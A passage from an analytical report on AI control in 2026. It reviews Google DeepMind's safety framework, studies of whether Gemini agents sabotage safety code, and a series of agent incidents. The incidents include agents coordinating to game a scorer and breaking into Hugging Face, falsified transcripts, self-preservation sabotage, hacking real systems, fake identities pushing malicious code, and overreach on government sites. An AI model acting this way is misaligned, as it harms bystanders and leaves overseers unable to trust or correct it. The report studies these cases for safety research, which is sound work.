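One exception fits poorly with the roadmap. At the stealth and situational awareness TCL, Google can accept the risk either because its safeguards are adequate or because it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would lead to significant harm through misalignment. The insider-threat argument was that a company should not rely on such a judgment. Google could reply that the TCL concerns less severe harm and so needs less protection. It offers no such alternative at the ML R&D CCLs, where a model's tendencies are only one consideration among several. Still, the exception relies heavily on tests of what models tend to do, such as DeepMind's tests of whether Gemini agents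 sabotage their work, and models increasingly recognise tests.

The only fixed deadline for a full assessment is a new model's first external deployment, and a developer can use a model internally well before then. Google says it also runs its risk process on versions still in development, "as appropriate". The rule on high-risk internal use takes effect once Google knows that a model has reached the relevant level, but Google has set no deadline for finding this out while a model is used only internally.

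### What Google found in Gemini 4 Argon

Google first released Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, and Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to its safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

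Releasing a model to vetted users first is a sensible precaution against misuse. Kovacs reports that Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide, and it is better for defenders to have such a tool before attackers do. Vetting users offers less protection against misalignment, because a well-meaning security engineer at a hospital may still connect an overeager agent to the hospital's network.

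Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against CCLs in all four risk areas and against TCLs in the two areas that have them. Its main findings on AI research are that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D and that people remained involved, even though Google was automating some components of the work. By the definitions in version 3.1, those findings would put Argon below both ML R&D CCLs, since one requires substantially faster progress and the other requires full automation of a team's work.

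Google tested Argon's safeguards against misuse in two areas, cyberattacks and CBRN. It measured how much harmful use the safeguards covered and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. Google also applies safeguards to models below a misuse CCL, so these tests do not imply that Argon had reached one.

Google treats ML R&D and misalignment as parts of loss-of-control risk. Under its own rules, it could release Argon generally only if it considered this risk acceptable, either because the model was below the relevant levels or because the company was satisfied with its safeguards or the model's tendencies. Besides testing capabilities, Google assessed loss-of-control risk more broadly and set out the assessment's key assumptions separately. This is good practice because outsiders can dispute an assumption without rerunning the tests. For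 example, if an assessment assumed that a model's written reasoning reveals its plans, the decline in monitorability that Taylor and colleagues describe would weaken the conclusion.

The alignment assessment covers overreach, the report's word for much the same behaviour as overeagerness. Google considers it together with cheating and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. For instance, a coding agent might delete a failing test to get a passing result. Grouping these behaviours under loss of control makes sense, because an overreaching agent has escaped part of its user's control, even if it was trying to help. Including them also takes the report beyond the framework's thresholds, which concern what a model is able to do, since an agent needs very little ability to cause harm such as deleting the wrong folder.

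The report also has a short section on AI control, which covers monitoring and prevention.

### How far people still steer the work

The finding that AI research had not accelerated is consistent with AI now writing a lot of code, because faster coding need not make research much faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 30 spent writing code and the rest spent choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. If AI halves the coding time, the project takes 85 days. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 70. "End-to-end" acceleration means a speedup of the whole process, which can be small even when a company has automated a large part of one stage.

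Google's finding that people remained involved is encouraging for oversight, because a person who steers a piece of work at least knows that it exists. But someone might steer work without reviewing it, for example by telling an agent to try a different method and never reading the code it produces. The risk also depends on which work people are involved in. Suppose a hypothetical company made 100,000 code changes in a month and people contributed to 90% of them. The other 10,000 would go through without human involvement, which would be harmless if they corrected spelling mistakes but could be dangerous if they changed access rules.

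Less than seven weeks after Argon's general release, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement in an interview as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

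The two statements can both be true, because AI might contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before if other sources have slowed. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. The News International also links AI's contribution to a faster launch schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

Under version 3.1, if Google decided that AI had made its progress "substantially" faster, the model responsible would reach the acceleration CCL. Google would then need a safety case and adequate safeguards before using the model for high-risk work inside the company, and the recommended security for the model's weights would rise to level 3. Google has not published a number for "substantially". It also has to decide how much of a gain comes from AI and how much from additional computing power, and outsiders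 have little independent evidence about this.

### Who checks Google's judgment

The GovAI reviewer's main criticism in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is that the procedure still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google chooses the thresholds, designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has a commercial interest in releasing the model. It can bring in outside experts "as needed", but does not commit to when it will do so, what they will see or what role they will have. The reviewer contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

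Some reliance on internal judgment is unavoidable. Nobody outside Google knows as much about how its models behave during development, and regulators have no agreed scientific test for loss-of-control risk. Google's practice is also better than its written commitments. The Argon report includes sections on independent external safety testing for all three kinds of misuse. But a company can drop a voluntary practice when a launch is urgent, which is when outside scrutiny would be most useful. In Argon's case, Dragan and Popa's account appeared on the day of the general release, so the public could not raise objections beforehand.

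Version 3.1 adds one paragraph on governance, which does not answer the criticism. Google writes that it has a comprehensive internal governance structure and has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and reducing risks. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating concerns. As the reviewer points out, it does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. These details matter a good deal because the framework leaves so much to judgment. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a safety team can stop a release or only advise against it.

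Google also promises to review the framework and its compliance with it at least once a year. Corporate governance bodies examine the results, so this check is internal too. Google's main commitment to inform outsiders applies to governments. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where doing so would make frontier AI safer. Google would first have to conclude that its own safeguards were inadequate, so the commitment would not help if the company were wrongly confident in them.

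The reviewer welcomes the TCLs because they prompt Google to act before a risk becomes severe, but finds the stealth and situational awareness level vaguely defined. The reviewer considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right, but version 3.1 does not specify which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Google assessed Argon against this level but can choose different tests for the next model.

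## Tests of whether Gemini agents sabotage their work

DeepMind runs propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do when it has the chance, while Google's capability thresholds concern what it could do if it tried. On 28 May 2026, three weeks before the AI Control Roadmap came out, DeepMind researchers published two studies of whether Gemini agents sabotage their work or the safeguards around them. Agents worked in simulated deployments in one study and on coding tasks from DeepMind's own safety research in the other. The results are relevant to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which lets the company accept some misalignment risk if it judges a model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

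Both studies test for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A scheming agent might damage a safety tool while appearing to do routine maintenance on it.

### How Gram simulates a deployment

In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave an agent some incentive for sabotage. Gram, short for Gauging Realistic Agentic Misbehavior, builds on Petri, an open-source tool that uses language models to test other language models. A researcher describes a scenario, and a model called the auditor simulates everything around the agent. The auditor writes the user's messages and makes up the contents of any file the agent opens. Researchers can simulate almost any deployment this way without putting real systems at risk, but an implausible file may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

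In some of the scenarios, sabotage would serve an instrumental goal, one that is useful to an agent whatever its other goals, such as staying in operation or gaining power. In the others, sabotage would help the agent finish a legitimate task by breaking a constraint the user left unstated. For example, an agent that tidies a company's storage would have the first kind of incentive if it found a memo announcing that a newer model will replace it, and the second if it could free enough space only by deleting the last backup.

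DeepMind's researchers found that standard Petri auditors often nudged the agent towards misbehaviour, sometimes quite explicitly. An auditor might even write the start of the agent's reply, including misaligned reasoning, and let the agent continue from there. This can show what a model does under pressure, but it is a poor test of what the model would do by itself. Gram therefore has an "observe" condition, in which the auditor only simulates the setting and watches, and a "red team" condition, in which the auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour, much as Petri does by default.

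Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and in up to 8% with the red-teaming auditor.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had similar trouble with auditors. They also built on Petri to test whether Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company. They instructed the auditor to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task troubling. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice. The tested models sometimes refused to do the changed task.

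Their study also shows why researchers need to check flagged runs by hand when the measured sabotage rate is a few per cent. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but people read a sample of these and found that all were false alarms. The models had usually given reasonable grounds for a choice that was not the best one.

All 17 scenarios contained an incentive to sabotage, so neither 2–3% nor 8% is an estimate of how often Gemini agents sabotage real work. Lindner and colleagues found that the rate tended to fall close to zero when they made the environments more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. That near-zero rate is more relevant to everyday use, while the higher rates show that the agents sometimes sabotage their work when something in the setting prompts them to.

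### Role-playing and goal-seeking

The researchers attribute much of the sabotage to excessive role-playing and excessive goal-seeking. In excessive role-playing, Gemini detects that a scenario is fictional and acts as a misaligned AI if the story seems to call for one. In excessive goal-seeking, it pursues the goal in its instructions with too little regard for unstated limits, especially if the prompt also encourages it to act independently.

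Lindner and colleagues attribute both goal-seeking and role-playing to "overeagerness". The word fits goal-seeking well, and DeepMind's later review of a million coding tasks also found that overeagerness was a common cause of flagged events. It fits role-playing less well, because an agent that plays a villain is overeager only in being too ready to supply what it thinks the scenario's author wants.

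More realistic tests should reduce role-playing because they contain fewer signs of fiction, but they should have less effect on goal-seeking because real users also leave limits unstated. Goal-seeking also appeared to grow stronger as models became more capable, which makes it the more worrying habit for a company that plans to give its agents longer and more open-ended tasks.

When the researchers presented the work online, a reader asked whether both habits might come from the same failure to give enough weight to unstated limits. One of the researchers suspected that the mechanisms were different but saw a "blurry middle" between them. A model often has good reason to be unsure how real its surroundings are, and that uncertainty can lead it to misjudge the stakes. If the storage agent mistakes a live customer database for a test copy, it will see little harm in clearing it.

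This weakens the comforting view that agents role-play only in fiction. An agent cannot reliably tell a fictional task from a real one, and some real tasks look contrived. An agent that mistook real work for part of a story could do damage while playing along.

The researchers also found notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. One of them thought this came from a mix of greater ability, worse alignment and more willingness to role-play, but had no good evidence about the proportions. The team had unpublished evidence that ability was not the whole explanation. A model that reasons about scheming may still decide against it, but the increase is concerning.

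### The budget spreadsheet

The auditor in a simulation like Gram's improvises, which makes it hard to find out why an agent misbehaved. If researchers change one sentence and rerun the scenario, the auditor may also write different messages and files, and any of these could explain a change in the agent's behaviour.

The team therefore built an investigator agent, which it calls exploratory. The investigator starts from a run in which a model misbehaved and rebuilds it as an environment that gives the model the same prompt and tools each time. It runs the model there and adjusts the environment until the misbehaviour recurs reliably. It then forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them by changing one element at a time.

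The researchers tried this on a case they already knew about, in which Gemini models sometimes acted to preserve themselves. The agent had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and could sabotage the task by, for example, leaving out that recommendation. The investigator found that most of the sabotage depended on one sentence, a threat about wiping the model's weights. The model sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs with that sentence and 0.2% without it.

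The experiment establishes what triggered the sabotage but gives less evidence of why. Removing the threat would reduce sabotage if the model was trying to protect itself, but also if it had no such goal and had recognised the start of a familiar story about an AI fighting for survival. Both explanations therefore predict the drop from 6.2% to 0.2%.

Sabotage also fell when the investigator removed wording that described the agent as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment". A concern for survival does not readily explain this, because those words have little to do with whether anyone will wipe the model's weights. They do make the prompt sound more like the beginning of a story or a safety test, which favours role-playing as the explanation. This does not settle the matter, since a model might also take the description as permission to act more boldly.

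A company that finds such a phrase in its own prompts can easily remove it. It is less reassuring that so little was needed to produce the behaviour, because companies discuss replacing one model with another in budgets, emails and planning documents, and an agent with access to them will eventually read about it.

### Honeypots in DeepMind's own code

The second study is narrower than Gram but more realistic. In computer security, a honeypot is a system that defenders set up to attract and catch attackers. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents. They give a model a task that includes an opportunity a misaligned agent could use to further its goals, but that an aligned agent would have no reason to take.

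The tasks come from the codebases Google uses for alignment research and closely resemble work the company already gives to AI internally. The researchers chose tasks in which the work itself involves a safeguard, and did not plant any weaknesses in the code. They ran the tests in isolation so that nothing the models did could affect production code or training.

The study used two set-ups:

- **Code review.** The model receives a series of changes to an internal safety codebase. It checks them for errors, fixes bugs and proposes improvements.
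- **Agentic coding.** An agent works in a sandbox with ordinary developer tools and carries out a task such as adding a feature to a safety codebase.

In one of the code review tasks, the changes include an upgrade to the model that Google uses to detect scheming. An aligned model would just review the upgrade, but a misaligned model that recognised what the code was for would have a motive to weaken it, because the code is used to monitor models like the reviewer.

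The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.0 Flash. They saw no scheming when they added nothing to the task. They then added "agency" prompts, which encouraged a model to think about its own situation or pursue goals more actively, but did not give it a hidden goal. Scheming was still rare. It appeared only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with two of the ten agency prompts, both written to heighten the model's awareness of its situation.

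Finally, the researchers gave the models hidden goals, with or without the agency prompts. One prompt made legal personhood for language models the agent's most important goal. The models then sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage, most often when they were working on code that monitored models like themselves.

The three models differed considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview needed less nudging and was more willing to role-play and take risks, while Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview often ignored the added prompts. Finding no sabotage in tests of one Gemini version is therefore weak evidence that the next version won't sabotage its work.

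The hidden-goal runs served mainly as a check on the tests. If no model ever fell for a honeypot, that could be because the tasks offered no real opportunity for sabotage or because the graders missed it. On every honeypot, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed more often with the added prompts than without them. The tests can therefore detect at least some scheming, which makes the finding of zero scheming in ordinary conditions more credible.

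A model that schemes because a prompt gave it a goal may be easier to catch than one that developed the goal in training and learned to hide it. Anthropic's tests of its own audits had the same limitation. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is a good result, but only for overt saboteurs, which a company would be most likely to notice anyway.

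*AutoHoney*, a related DeepMind paper, builds honeypots automatically and extends them to four production codebases and several frontier models. The researchers introduced conflicting goals through the system prompt, planted documentation or cues in the code. Having such a goal strongly predicted how often a model schemed, as did the severity of the threat it faced and the scope of its task. Urgency made little difference. The content of the goal mattered less than its presence, and even an instruction to promote mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming.

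A model that acts on a goal in its prompt is in one sense following instructions, which training rewards, so these results don't show that Gemini or any other model secretly cares about pencils. The source of the goals matters more, because a company controls its own system prompts but can't vouch for every document an agent reads. Prompt injection also works through planted documents.

### When a model suspects a test

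A propensity evaluation is informative only if the model would behave in much the same way outside it. Gemini sometimes recognised Gram's scenarios as tests. It then usually acted more safely, which would make the measured rate too low. But sometimes it acted less safely, for example when it concluded that the scenario tested its skill at deception and that it ought to pass. In the honeypot study too, models were more likely to scheme when they assumed that the test measured their ability to scheme, or that they were supposed to want to survive. *AutoHoney* also reports that awareness of a test usually suppressed scheming across its models, with notable exceptions.

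When a reader asked the DeepMind team which effect was larger overall, one of the researchers answered that any total would depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, and that Gram was partly meant to avoid averaging complicated behaviour into a few numbers. This is a fair answer, but it means that nobody can correct the 2–3% figure for test awareness, or even tell whether the corrected figure would be higher or lower.

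Test awareness was less of a problem in the honeypots. Krakovna and colleagues found low rates of it, and when it did occur, the added agency prompts had usually triggered it rather than the environments themselves, as one would expect when the tasks are more or less real.

Another reader questioned whether the true rate was that low. The reader wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had found much higher awareness in similar sabotage evaluations, and had confirmed it by asking a model to tell apart two transcripts, one from a test and one from comparable real use. The reader asked whether DeepMind had tried this. One of the researchers replied that it had not, and expected that the method would give higher numbers for DeepMind's tests too. But the researcher would treat those numbers as an upper bound, possibly a loose one, because a model can spot a test much more easily after being told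 that one of two transcripts is a test.

The reply is convincing but limited. If the right transcript in every pair seems very slightly more artificial to a model than the other, the model will score 100% when it has to choose. Yet it might never have suspected either transcript had it seen them separately during its work.

In a second reply, DeepMind's side gave two reasons to expect models to show more unprompted awareness of being tested in the institute's evaluations. The institute had adapted outside codebases to resemble Anthropic's, whereas DeepMind used Google's own code directly, and Claude models are more aware of tests than Gemini models. The reader had not named a report. Souly and colleagues did compare pairs of transcripts, but a model simulated the codebase in their study, so the reply may refer to a different evaluation by the institute.

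How well models appear to recognise tests depends heavily on the method used to measure it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it did not reason before answering and 17.1% when it did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. In the paired comparison, the models had to distinguish ordinary coding tasks run in the simulation from the institute's real use of Claude Code. Most scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached only 62%. When the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models identified the tests much more accurately.

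Unlike the paired comparison, counting unprompted mentions can underestimate awareness, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the institute's study, but the researchers could not see its reasoning and so had less text to search. The count can also overestimate awareness, because a model may raise the possibility of a test and then carry on as if the task were real. DeepMind's low figure for the honeypots is based on unprompted awareness, so results from a paired comparison would also be useful, even as a loose upper bound.

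Souly and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment can look fake, for instance because a file is too convenient, which better simulation can fix. The task itself can also seem too dramatic to be real. When their models explained why they had classified a sabotage scenario as a test, they often cited its high stakes. Better simulation can't remove this clue, because the risk that researchers want to study arises only in high-stakes work.

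Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion of the second kind need not invalidate a test. Agents doing the same high-stakes work in deployment would be just as suspicious, so their behaviour in the test would still be representative. The argument is sound, but together with Gram's findings it implies that agents doing real, sensitive work will sometimes believe they are in a test. This should usually make Gemini more careful, but it may occasionally lead the model to role-play a misbehaving agent while handling real files.

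In the Gram results, Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage tended to fall as the tests became more realistic. This is reassuring, because sabotage should have risen if Gemini were behaving well only because it recognised tests. The finding is evidence against a crude kind of scheming, in which a model misbehaves as soon as a setting looks real, but it does not rule out a more patient kind. As Souly and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests, a model might sabotage safety research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, or wait for some other trigger.

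The same problem affects tests of ability. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it and so appear to fall below one of Google's thresholds. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### Whether low rates weaken the case for control

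One could read the two studies as weakening the case for AI control. The most realistic tests found no scheming in ordinary conditions, and the researchers conclude that current Gemini models do not appear to be coherently misaligned. If the agents are not scheming, a company might reasonably spend less on watching for it.

A low rate of sabotage can't refute the insider-threat argument, but it does affect how much precaution is justified. The studies are evidence against these three Gemini models spontaneously sabotaging safety code during normal work. Someone who put the chance at one in ten before reading them should now put it considerably lower.

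The rate of scheming that a test can rule out depends partly on the number of runs. If a model schemes with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no scheming in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If researchers saw no scheming in a hypothetical 3,000 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. Across a million tasks with a similar opportunity, that would mean up to 1,000 cases of sabotage. A company running tens of thousands of agents needs to rule out much lower rates than a test of ordinary size can detect.

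On the other reading, the important result is how easily the behaviour changed. A threat of replacement raised the rate of sabotage in the spreadsheet case about thirtyfold, and two agency prompts were enough to bring out scheming in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview without any hidden goal. When a reader suggested that much of what Gram measures might be a response to certain phrases rather than misalignment, one of the researchers replied that a model too sensitive to such phrases is effectively misaligned, and that "humanity will not succeed in avoiding all trigger phrases if they are there." The researcher was unsure whether being willing to play a misaligned part differs in any important way from being easily triggered into misalignment.

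The second reading seems stronger for deployed agents. Developers test a model with a limited set of prompts, but customers and colleagues then write their own, and the agent also reads unchecked documents. Many companies want their agents to show initiative and may well describe them as powerful and autonomous. A safeguard that works regardless of the prompt, such as a login that can't change the monitors' code, protects against all of these cases, including those nobody thought to test.

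However, prompt sensitivity justifies only some forms of control. If most sabotage comes from role-playing and goal-seeking, some of the cheapest remedies are better prompts, better training and access limits. The studies give less support to expensive monitoring designed to catch a patient, deceptive schemer. The case for such monitoring rests more on what future models might do and how hard it would be to notice when they start.

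The researchers argue that if a model misbehaved in a honeypot test without any added prompt, it would be strong evidence of misalignment. Passing is much weaker evidence of alignment, so the tests are most useful for detecting misalignment, with developers rerunning them on each new model. The three Gemini models in the study were no longer Google's newest by October 2026, when the company released Gemini 4 Argon.

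Other developers also treat tests as only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short. An advantage of monitoring is that it shows how agents behave on the prompts people actually use.

Agents can also do harm without sabotage. DeepMind's researchers found no coherent misalignment but concluded that overeagerness creates real risks for autonomous deployments. In September 2026, less than four months after these studies reported a low rate of sabotage, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test, according to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026).

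## The agent incidents of 2026

DeepMind said in June 2026 that it had not written its AI Control Roadmap in response to any incident of its own. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins three months later. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported several cases of their own, and outside investigators had examined the largest. These cases help test DeepMind's argument because they show how far an agent can get before anyone notices.

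In October 2026, the U.S. agencies NIST, NSA and CISA named such events "control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises either a limit its operator set on the task or a measure meant to keep people in charge. Prompt injection does not count, because an attacker gave the instruction. Like DeepMind's insider-threat argument, the definition does not depend on motive, so it covers both overeager and scheming agents.

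### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents fully isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them made contact on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.) Agents with impossible tasks were looking for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. Hundreds joined collective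 projects to find one, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to supply information to the rest. On 11 July, this work led to an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The agents could already produce the correct flags, but they held back because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked a real company partly to get around this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built. The same belief led them to look for ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. Such falsification could undermine any company's plan to rely on reviewing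 transcripts afterwards.

The limits separating the agents from each other and from the outside world both failed. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the intrusion publicly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the company announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent in its systems, with considerable help from its own AI-based defences. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. The institute, an American nonprofit that works on security policy, points out that an AI company that defends itself with AI is an unusual target. Many other organisations would have been slower to notice the intrusion.

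OpenAI also had some warning. It acknowledged that the weakness in its sandbox was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The American agencies would probably call those attempts near-misses, meaning events that carried a foreseeable risk of becoming a control incident. Following them up would have given OpenAI a reason to repair the sandbox before a more persistent model came along. The institute also reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had worked together in early May to plan the hack, two months before the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

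OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of the incident. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general instructed it to preserve its records.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts may be inaccurate, but the main finding does not depend on them. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's remedies. OpenAI could redact their report, but they write that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

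That finding supports the claim by DeepMind's Rohin Shah that agents differ systematically from human staff. A dishonest employee has to recruit accomplices one at a time, at some risk, whereas here more than 50 agents found the board within hours of the first message. A reviewer who read only one agent's transcript might have seen little more than a hacking exercise going badly, because much of the danger came from what the agents were doing together.

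### Claude's hacking tests on the open internet

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened, the earliest in April. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports.

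In one run, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that a step it was considering would be a real attack, and "not okay, and surely not the intended solution", if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that the setting was staged and took the step. Code that it had put online ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. DeepMind's researchers had worried in May that a model unsure whether its surroundings were real might misjudge the stakes, and this run is a fairly clear example.

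But the mistake only partly explains what happened. When Anthropic later edited the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. A warning that the systems are real may therefore not be enough to stop an agent with a hacking task and an open connection.

Anthropic found these cases only by searching old transcripts, and its first search missed one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The first search had left those transcripts out, which in DeepMind's terms was a failure of coverage.

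Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million, just under 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search was much larger than DeepMind's, which covered a million coding tasks, but it relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, the kind of arrangement Dawn Song objected to in DeepMind's plan. Since Claude did find the cases Anthropic already knew about, it can recognise at least a blatant break-in.

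Anthropic has notified everyone affected. It calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow because the models kept to their assigned exercise, worked alone and did not try to hide the evidence. The Hugging Face attack looks considerably worse in the last two respects, since the agents coordinated and falsified records.

### A British test with the internet switched on

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests in which it had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the agents' full capabilities. No sandbox had failed. According to Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the institute ran seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol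 for the other two.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 created fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute had no purpose-built real-time monitor for the tests, but it detected unusual network traffic through its general monitoring and declared a security incident. The maintainer, who had never agreed to be part of the test, stopped the code by rejecting it, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

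Experts disagree about how significant this is. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker. She thinks talk of rogue AI obscures the decisions of the people who set up the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when those look useful. He says the developers have strong commercial reasons to train this behaviour out of their models but have not managed to do so.

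Mitchell is right that the institute's set-up made trouble likely, and some of its prompts were also misconfigured. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, and it isn't clear that better test design would have prevented that. The next group of incidents further supports Hobbhahn's reading, because nobody had asked those agents to hack anything.

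### Government websites and the Medicare portal

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude overstepping on real websites during tests and everyday internal work. The tasks included web research, scientific analysis, collecting data and filling in forms. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of its own tool for reading web pages. Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction when the task can't be finished as given, which DeepMind would call overeagerness.

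Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one such task. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

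In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Some other cases also involved federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

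The limit that failed in the visa case was mostly unwritten. The agent could reach the live site, and it did not treat the instruction to "fill in the practice form" as ruling out the real one. A monitor would have struggled to catch this, because submitting a form is normal work for a web agent and looks the same whether or not the form is real. A list of permitted websites would have been simpler and more reliable than a monitor.

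OpenAI's worst delay followed a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. One of its agents breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

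| Incident | When the agent acted | When it came to light | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Early to mid-July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July | About a week at most |
| Earliest Claude hacking-test incident | January | Anthropic found it in August | About seven months |
| Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | About three months |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic detected and reported it about two months later | About two months |
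| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic made them public in October | Two to five months |

The gaps are not strictly comparable, because some end when the developer found the problem and others when a government or the public heard about it. This matters most for the Medicare breach. OpenAI needed better monitoring if it took three months to notice the breach, but that would have made no difference to the Australian government if OpenAI noticed within a day and said nothing. The shortest gap in the table is from the one case where the victim had strong defences of its own.

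### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

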